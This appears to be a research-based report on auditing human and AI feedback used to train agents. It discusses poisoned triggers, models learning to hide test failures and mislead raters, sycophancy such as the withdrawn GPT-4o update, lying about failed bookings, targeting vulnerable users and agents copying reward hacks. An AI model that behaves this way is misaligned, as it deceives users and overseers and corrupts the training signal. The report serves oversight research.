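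The agent learns different things depending on how the retailer uses those five votes. If the retailer trains the reward model on all five, the gap settles at ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, a mild preference. If it first replaces the votes with the majority's answer, the choice appears unanimous and the gap keeps widening during training. The agent then learns to treat a 3–2 split as though nobody had objected. Keeping the individual votes and a record of who cast them also lets the retailer train separate reward models for groups that want different things.

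Ghafouri and colleagues accept that real differences should stay in the data, but they object that methods for representing those differences assume the answers are preferences. It helps to distinguish disagreement between raters from inconsistency in one rater's answers. A rater who prefers the apology every time, whatever the wording or order, has a view that the retailer should probably keep. If she prefers the apology on Monday and the money on Thursday, her answers show little preference to represent.

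Answers that change with context aren't always noise. A rater who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, and training on it as a weak preference is defensible. Ghafouri and colleagues agree, but only if her answer changes because of something relevant to the case, and not because of the order of the replies or a change of wording. A better statistical model, with a separate reliability for each rater, would help with careless raters. But it would still treat the difference between having no opinion and weighing the case differently today as a matter of degree, though the first is a reason to drop the answer and the second a reason to ask a better question.

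Consistency checks also miss differences in how raters understand the question. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean kind, and each may apply her own meaning consistently. The retailer can detect these differences by asking a few raters to explain their choices aloud. It can also avoid much of the problem by asking about one thing at a time, as Jin and colleagues did by attaching a written criterion to every comparison.

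None of this applies to questions of fact, such as whether a sole has worn through. The agent shouldn't learn to compromise between conflicting answers to those questions.

### Answers pasted from AI, and sabotage

A rater who is paid by the task can save time by asking a chatbot which of two replies is better and submitting its answer. The organisation then gets the chatbot's judgment, including its usual errors, instead of the human judgment it paid for. The usual checks can make this look like an improvement, because the chatbot will pass most control items and two raters who use the same one will agree almost perfectly. A sudden rise in kappa is therefore as suspicious as a fall.

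Some organisations use AI labels openly. For part of their training data, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o write a preference and mark which of two outputs it favoured, then used three other models to verify the label. Anyone who uses that data can take its origin into account, which is impossible when someone secretly pastes in AI output.

An auditor can examine raters' written explanations, such as those in the Community Alignment project, but it is risky to rely only on automatic detectors of AI writing. Suppose a chatbot wrote 50 of 1,000 explanations, and a detector catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It flags 40 chatbot explanations and about 48 human ones, so more than half of the flagged explanations were written by people. Several signs together are better evidence, such as a 20-second judgment on two long replies followed by a fluent paragraph that appears all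 at once. A short call in which the rater talks through three of her recent choices will usually show whether a chatbot wrote her explanations.

Deliberate poisoning is harder to find. A saboteur wants to teach the agent a specific behaviour, such as approving refunds whenever a complaint contains a certain phrase. She can judge honestly the rest of the time, so she passes the control items and agrees with her colleagues. If 20 of the month's 10,000 labels are poisoned, a random sample of 300 has a 46% chance of including at least one, and a single odd label looks like a mistake. The risk is greater when comparisons come from ordinary users, because a saboteur can open many accounts.

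The retailer can make sabotage by a rater harder by limiting how much of the data one person supplies and by having two randomly assigned people judge anything that involves a payout. It can also fit the reward model repeatedly, leaving out a different rater each time, and look for cases where the scores depend heavily on one person. Such a case isn't proof of sabotage, since an expert may be the only rater who knows about glued soles, but the auditor can then read that person's labels. The retailer should also test the trained agent by giving it pairs of complaints that differ only in an irrelevant phrase and checking that its decisions don't change. This test finds only phrases that somebody thinks to try, so none of these checks can rule out a well-hidden trigger.

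### What outside assessors saw in late 2026

An organisation that audits its own feedback has reasons to judge it leniently, particularly if bad results would delay a release. In autumn 2026, two leading AI companies let outside assessors work inside them on a larger scale than before.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact some information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built.

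METR's first large report from this work was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not about feedback. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The listed data does not include records of who rated Anthropic's models or how often the raters were wrong.

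Readers can't check much of the evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked why, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, said the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She declined to give the committee the full report, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. An audit of feedback could have the same problem, because Anthropic gives training information as an example of what it considers commercially sensitive.

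OpenAI's programme comes closer to the training data. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, which say that assessors may receive "training and evaluation data" if their assessment needs it:

| Assessor | Subject | Access that bears on training |
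|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, records of its attempts in training, and monitoring records |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Selected models and saved versions, "relevant training data" and records of changes made during training |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected tests and many transcripts from training and test runs |
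| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The models' internal workings |

Part of a planned Apollo Research project at OpenAI comes closest to an audit of feedback. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI and will examine, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to undermine human control. To answer that, they have to look at what the training rewarded. They would be looking for rewards that a model could earn by, for example, hiding a mistake from a rater.

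It is unclear how much the assessors will see. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said that the programme fell far short of OpenAI's promise of employee-level access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six weeks of access are not "employee-like". Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion.

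Even full access on these terms would cover only part of the audit. An auditor can tell from a transcript and its reward that training favoured a bad answer, but not whether the rater misread the case, followed an outdated instruction or pasted in a chatbot's opinion. Apollo Research has separately proposed that third parties should routinely review training runs, including the reward signals and example data that developers use. To check the human ratings, reviewers would also need the rating logs, the instructions and permission to have independent people re-rate a random sample. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published terms don't mention any of these.

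## Can people judge work beyond their own skill, and can AI help them?

An audit can find bad feedback only if somebody can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose the retailer has a coding agent rewrite the software that calculates refunds. The clerks can't read code, and a programmer may need a day to find one mistake in a thousand lines. Training rewards the agent for work the rater believes is good, so if she can't see an error, the agent gets the same reward for hiding it as for avoiding it, and hiding it is often easier.

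*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem partial observability. A rater's scores can't depend on something she doesn't see. In one experiment the paper cites, raters watched flat images of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of towards the object, because the two looked the same on screen. The paper adds that a shortage of time can have the same effect as a shortage of information, which would apply to a log that nobody has time to read.

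### How training comes to reward a hidden failure

Suppose the coding agent changes the refund software and a test then fails. The agent can mention the failure in its final report or leave it out, and the rater sees only the report. She values a working change at +1 and a broken one at −1. An honest report tells her that the change is broken, so she values it at −1. If the report mentions no failure, she assumes there is a 90% chance that the change works, and values it at

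0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

With a gap of 1.8, the preference formula predicts that she will choose the silent report 86% of the time, even though both changes are equally broken. Training then makes the agent more likely to leave failures out, whether or not it intends to.

To solve the problem, the rater has to see the test log, or the retailer has to penalise concealment heavily whenever somebody discovers it. Being more suspicious won't solve it, because even if the rater thinks that half of all silent reports conceal a failure, she values them at 0, which is still better than −1.

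Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that the rater judges sensibly on what she sees, and that the same events always look the same to her. Under these assumptions, unless training produces the best possible policy, the agent makes its results look better than they are, wastes effort on making a good impression, or both. In their example, an agent that installs software can send error messages where the user never sees them. An agent might waste effort by filling its logs with unnecessary detail.

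If developers knew exactly what a rater could see and what she would infer from it, they could sometimes use her ratings to work out what she really wanted. In other cases, several goals would fit her ratings equally well. Developers rarely know a rater's beliefs that precisely, so showing her more is usually more practical.

### Do trained models learn to mislead raters?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train small language models on two tasks. They had people judge the models' work from before and after training, without telling them which was which. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. In the second task, the model wrote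 a program. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues knew the correct answers and paid people more for accurate judgments.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from people's general preferences between chatbot replies and once with a reward model that had learned from judgments of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

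| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong work that people approved | Judgments that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. With the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which reanalyses the result. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they weren't making less effort.

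However, the training had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code had cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in at least about 86% of cases. The reward model never saw the passage. When they gave both models the full text and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human part of the study.

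The original experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary training makes models this misleading, since a model that can earn its reward by being right may well do so. But it does accidentally demonstrate partial observability, because a reward model that can't see the passage has little to reward except a persuasive argument. The critique also doesn't change the finding that people who had the passage still approved 70% of the wrong answers, however the model had learned to write them. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in released products, though there the feedback came from users.

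*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with a more capable model and a better set-up, but with an AI grader instead of people. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. The rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. The decline began sooner with an even weaker grader. The researchers could see the decline only because they had an answer key, which the retailer would not have for most of its agent's work.

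### More time and a view of the results

More time helps raters find errors that are visible but slow to spot, but it doesn't help a clerk who can't read code check a program. It may not be enough even for someone who can follow the work. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checked summaries with no time limit and still missed over half of the critical errors.

Raters can also judge work after seeing its results. *RLHS* (2025) found that people who rated an AI adviser at the end of a conversation often misjudged how useful it had been, and that training on their ratings made the adviser worse at serving them. It proposes letting raters experience the consequences before they give feedback. For example, the retailer could run the new refund software on last year's orders and show the clerks what it would have paid. They could then spot a $900 refund for a $90 pair of shoes without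 reading any code. This works less well for faults that appear only in rare cases, such as an order paid in two currencies, because last year's records may not include one.

### Splitting the work and finding the evidence

A person who can't judge a whole answer may be able to judge its parts. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for each one, quotes what it finds and gives a verdict. On 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, the AI's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for an individual person and 80.6% for the majority view of several people.

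Human verdicts still helped where the AI was uncertain. The system measured certainty by running the AI 50 times on each sentence and checking how often the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences with 62% agreement or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tried ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. When people saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. When they saw only the search results and quotations, they did better, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. This evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. But as people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and seeing the AI's assessment made their judgments worse. An organisation that offers such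 help should therefore keep testing whether its raters still benefit.

Splitting also has a weakness, because every part of an answer can be correct when the whole is wrong. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes a model that solves a problem in mathematical analysis by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that contains the answer. It makes no mistakes, but it avoids the analysis that the problem was meant to test. When a step-by-step checker looked for such shortcuts, only about 42% of the solutions it flagged contained one. A step-by-step check would also pass the refund that the agent split into six payments.

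### Criticism written by AI

An AI critic reads the agent's work and lists possible faults, so the rater has to confirm faults instead of finding them. In McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues' *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI trained critics to comment on code from ChatGPT. People preferred the critics' comments to human reviewers' comments in 63% of cases where the code had naturally occurring errors. The critics also found hundreds of errors in training data that raters had marked as flawless, so they could help auditors as well as raters.

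AI critics also invent faults, which can lead a rater to reject good work. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone but reported fewer imaginary ones, so they helped mainly by filtering out false alarms.

More recent AI critics still miss many errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This is worrying for oversight because an agent that hides a failed test also leaves out information. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so combining all the systems' comments might also leave someone with many of them to check.

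A shared critique can make raters agree without improving their judgment. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people scored a conference paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 after reading the same AI critique of it. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to prove much, but an auditor who looked only at agreement would have mistaken this for an improvement. One simple precaution is to have raters record their judgment before they see the critique.

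People's opinions of the critics are also weak evidence, because a critic can sound thorough and still be wrong. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) collected 5,834 survey responses in a trial at a large AI conference. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The paper also tested the system on planted errors, which is better evidence.

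### Two AIs arguing opposite sides

In a debate, two AI models defend different answers and a human judge decides which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, in the hope that exposing a false claim would be easier than defending it. The judge doesn't need to find the flaw in an argument, because the opposing model can win by pointing it out. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time.

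Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it at about 60%. When the adviser was wrong and the person had started out right, the person gave up the correct answer in about half of the sessions.

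In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on more obscure scientific topics across five experiments. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but guessing would have been right half the time. A single adviser again made no significant difference.

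Combining several judges' verdicts helped somewhat more. A vote weighted by each judge's confidence was right 65.3% of the time after a debate, up from 45.8% before it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further. Judges who reported at least 75% confidence after a debate were right 74% of the time, so an organisation could accept these verdicts and send the others to a specialist.

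Judges can also respond to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to include jargon, padding, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to an early impression. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 points on average, with a wide uncertainty range of about 3 to 14 points, whether or not that side accused the real culprit. The researchers kept only speeches that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary speeches might have less effect. But training would also favour whatever sways the judge, so the selected speeches may be similar to what a trained debater would learn to produce.

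Kenton and colleagues found that debate can slow this kind of exploitation, at least in mathematics. They trained one model to both solve problems and criticise solutions. The weaker grader read both the solution and the criticism, then voted eight times. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the answer key. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer than without a critic.

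The researchers had to limit each criticism to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, because the grader wrongly rated long criticisms as better. But a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a complicated fault properly. No people took part, so the result doesn't show that training against human judges would be equally stable.

Debate is also slow. Each of Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes. If the retailer used debate for all 10,000 of its monthly comparisons, the sessions would take more than 1,800 hours a month, or about 92 hours for each of its 20 raters. It would have to reserve debate for a few important cases.

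### Replacing raters with AI graders

Low cost is a strong reason to let AI graders apply written criteria in place of human raters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared graders on about 5,000 judgments from existing collections of human ratings. The most expensive of its three main language-model graders made all of these judgments in 16 minutes for about $20.

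The table shows how often a grader chose exactly the same level as the average human rating. For comparison, it also shows how often one human rater matched the average of the others.

| Work | One human rater | Three language-model graders |
|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays | 51% | 14–30% |
| Whole conversations | 65% | 47–57% |
| Single turns in a conversation | 64% | 58–61% |
| Chat replies about a given topic | 62% | 59–66% |
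| Chat replies in a given character | 73% | 58–61% |
| Answers to everyday questions | 55% | 65–72% |

The graders did as well as a person on some work but much worse on essays, although a specially trained grader matched the raters on essays as well. On everyday questions, a rule that considered only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer scored 68%, about the same as the graders, so their success there is less impressive than it looks.

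Graders can come closer to specialists' judgments when specialists explain how they judge. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o five yes-or-no criteria for replies to people in crisis, such as whether the reply checked for a risk of suicide. Psychologists also wrote out their reasoning on sample replies for the grader to follow. Its scores correlated with the specialists' at about 0.45, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for earlier methods. This is a clear improvement, but it still leaves a lot of disagreement for work in which a mistake could lead to a death.

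Adding graders doesn't fix errors they share. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the mistakes that a fast grader called Jev made most confidently. The language-model graders repeated its wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models repeated the same errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three graders was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single grader was right 89.55% of the time.

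Combining Litvak's systems did help, but he was pooling lists of faults, and only one system has to find a fault for it to be listed. When graders vote on a verdict, most of them have to be right for the verdict to be right. An organisation with several AI models may therefore gain more by using them as critics than by asking them to vote.

A grader is also least reliable on the work people most need it for. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* found that AI graders mostly missed shortcuts in problems they couldn't solve themselves. If the grader is a copy of the agent, it will probably share the agent's gaps, and debate doesn't reliably make up for them. In Carro and colleagues' tests without assigned beliefs, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90% but lowered a small open model's from 72% to 48%.

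### Who checks the grader?

People still have to write the criteria and settle disputes about their meaning. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, three AI graders checked the same 300 solutions for shortcuts. Two flagged about 26% of them and the third flagged 46%, apparently because it applied a stricter reading of the criteria. Counting the graders' votes doesn't show which reading the people who wrote the criteria intended.

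People also have to judge a calibration sample, a set of cases that they and the grader both score. Most of Rao and Callison-Burch's graders were harsher than human raters. This does no harm if a grader takes the same amount off every answer. But if it takes a point off only for informal writing, the agent will learn to write formally, whatever the customer wants. A calibration sample can reveal this if it includes enough informal replies.

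The retailer should send raters some confident verdicts, chosen at random, as well as the cases in which the grader is unsure. Jain and colleagues' method worked because their AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, but if people saw only the unsure cases, a confident error that every grader shares would never reach them.

Even experts find it hard to check a grader. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI grader's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. At those rates, if a grader made 10,000 assessments and 500 were wrong, experts would catch 220 errors, miss 280 and object to 950 correct assessments.

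Supporters of AI assistance think it can keep human judgment in charge as agents improve. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that people and AI assistants with different strengths can outperform either alone. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to keep up with improving agents better than other methods, because the critic improves along with the agent. Experiments by Jain, Rahman and Carro and their colleagues all support the more modest claim that the right kind of help makes people more accurate.

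A person with an AI assistant may end up approving whatever it recommends, which would give control to a model nobody has checked. DeepMind's paper warns that raters might always defer to a persuasive explanation. In Jain and colleagues' study, raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdicts. The concern is strongest when a grader supplies the whole reward, because an error in the grader then affects every attempt.

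Which side is right probably depends on how much of the assistant's work people can check independently. The evidence in favour comes from tasks where somebody knew the answer, and no experiment can directly measure accuracy on work that nobody can check. Researchers instead use a test called sandwiching, in which less skilled people use AI help to judge work that experts can judge without it. The retailer could give its clerks 200 code changes that programmers have already examined, some with planted faults and some with a failed test deleted from the report. If the clerks and their AI assistant miss most of the deleted tests, the retailer shouldn't train the agent on their judgments. If they catch nearly all of them, it can trust their judgments somewhat, but only on changes about as difficult as those its programmers could check.

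## Who supervises an agent that keeps learning after release?

Nobody reviews most of the individual signals a released agent learns from. Before release, raters usually work from written instructions and pass a test. A customer who presses a thumbs-down button has had no training and may only be annoyed about a slow delivery. Organisations therefore tend to check the updated agent instead of the feedback, and some changes reach the agent without anyone checking either.

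### Four ways a released agent changes

The retailer could retrain its agent every month on customers' ratings and on the edits clerks make to its draft replies. Meta did something similar with the AI characters that people chat to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions. Software removed conversations that failed privacy and safety checks and picked a varied sample of the rest. Trained annotators then compared replies and rewrote bad ones, and their choices supplied the main reward. Signals from users, such as a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes, played a smaller part because they stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

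The code editor Cursor trained its Tab model directly on how users responded to its suggestions. The model suggests the programmer's next edit, which she accepts by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of the reward, in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is 25%, the expected reward is 0.25 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0, so the model learns to show nothing when the chance is lower. Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next. With over 400 million requests a day, people could review only a tiny fraction of the signals.

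An agent can also change without retraining, by keeping notes. Suppose the refund agent writes down that customers who send a video should get their money immediately. The note affects the next request, and no clerk sees it unless the retailer requires someone to approve new notes.

Finally, agents that work together can copy one another. One agent's finished work becomes an example for the rest, often after only an automatic check.

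The risk of learning from the public was already clear in March 2016. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive tweets, and that the company apologised two days after launching it.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

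OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked good when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree). User ratings probably added to the problem, because they can favour agreeable replies.

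OpenAI did not publish the reward weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 40% of the reward and the main signal makes up the rest, the honest reply gets 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 and the flattering one gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.78. Training then favours the flattering reply, even though it scores lower on the main signal.

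Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experienced staff talk to the model and tried it on a small number of users. The model did well on the automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Users in the trial seemed to like the model, but this was weak evidence because the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for earning good ones.

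Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against favourable numbers and launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, but later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early use and feedback had shown OpenAI that the model was behaving badly. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before each conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a few days of bad advice could have reached many of them, and restoring the previous version did not undo the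 advice already given.

OpenAI then promised to change its reviews so that behaviour problems, including deception and personality, could block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce small updates and their known limitations. This is the company's own account, and it does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

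### What training on approval teaches

Experiments had given some warning of this. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. After a few rounds of training, the model was telling users that the booking had succeeded.

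In another task, users talked about temptations such as drugs or theft. Only 2% of them gave good ratings to a reply that encouraged the harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of missing these users entirely.

The obvious remedies worked badly. Adding ordinary safety training, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard tests. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the model being trained then learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather.

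Williams and colleagues used simulated users and designed some of them to reward harm. The experiment therefore shows what training on approval can produce, but not how often this happens.

The model could target vulnerable users because it could tell who they were. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a model can't. Some simulated users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied their share from none to half. They then tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and readers give a verdict.

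For every extra 10 percentage points of validation-seeking users in training, the model cleared 3 to 4 percentage points more of the people whom readers had judged at fault. Asking for honesty barely helped. In models trained with a quarter or a half of validation-seeking users, the rise was 11 points for people who asked to be told if they were wrong and 13 for those who did not. The models could still tell good behaviour from bad about as well as before, but they excused everyone more readily. Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy did not detect the change. Zhang and colleagues recommend that organisations audit and report the mix of users they train on. Their main results come from one small model, again with simulated users.

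Meta tried training on approval from real users, and the effects were milder. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart emoji, then combined its predictions, at different weights, with helpfulness and safety. The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them, or about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also said goodbye to users who weren't leaving, because users often give hearts at the end of a conversation. A lower weight produced 9.7% more hearts and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. Heart counts don't measure whether anyone received bad advice.

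*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) suggests a more direct remedy, deriving a way to stay as close as possible to the usual result of training while preventing sycophancy from rising above its level in the original model. This requires a reliable measure of sycophancy, which the standard tests did not provide in the experiments above.

### Estimating how careful each user is

Users also have an advantage over paid raters because they know what they wanted when they asked. But some users click at random rather than choosing carefully, and an organisation can't put control items into customers' own conversations.

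Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way round this. The system shows each user two replies, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, without saying which is which. Careful users should choose the stronger model's reply more often. If μ is the share of comparisons that the stronger model should win, and η is the user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, the chance that she chooses the stronger model is

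1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, a half-attentive one 62% and a random clicker 50%. Over 50 comparisons, the attentive user would pick it about 37 times and the random clicker about 25. If the retailer kept only users who picked the stronger model at least 31 times, it would lose about 2% of the fully attentive users and keep about 6% of the random clickers. Cai and Li use a more flexible statistical method that estimates the spread of attentiveness across all users at once.

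They tested the filter with 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each, and trained a model on the choices of the 80% who seemed most attentive. In one test, that model beat the original 67% of the time, compared with 63% for a model trained on everyone's choices. In other tests, the gain ranged from one to six points. The filter didn't help when both replies came from the same model, since there was no stronger model to prefer.

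However, the simulated users behaved exactly as the formula assumes, and real users may not. Someone who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's shorter replies would look careless. More importantly, attentive users can still give misleading feedback. A customer whose refund the agent correctly refuses may read the whole reply and still press thumbs-down. The retailer could reduce this problem by using customers' choices to train the agent's wording and leaving decisions about payment to its own raters.

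### When agents copy one another

A supervisor who corrects one agent may leave its mistake in a record that many other agents read. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how cheating spreads this way in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. Agents could stay honest either by pointing out the faulty test or by handing in correct code and letting that test fail.

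Agents of the main model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, and what the record contained made a large difference:

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
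| An accepted cheat, and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat, and the same warning | 20% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The AI reviewer approved only one cheat out of 172, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat copied it. In other experiments, most agents copied a cheat marked as rejected. One likely reason is that even a rejected cheat shows how to pass the test, while every honest solution in the record fails it.

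Cheating also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

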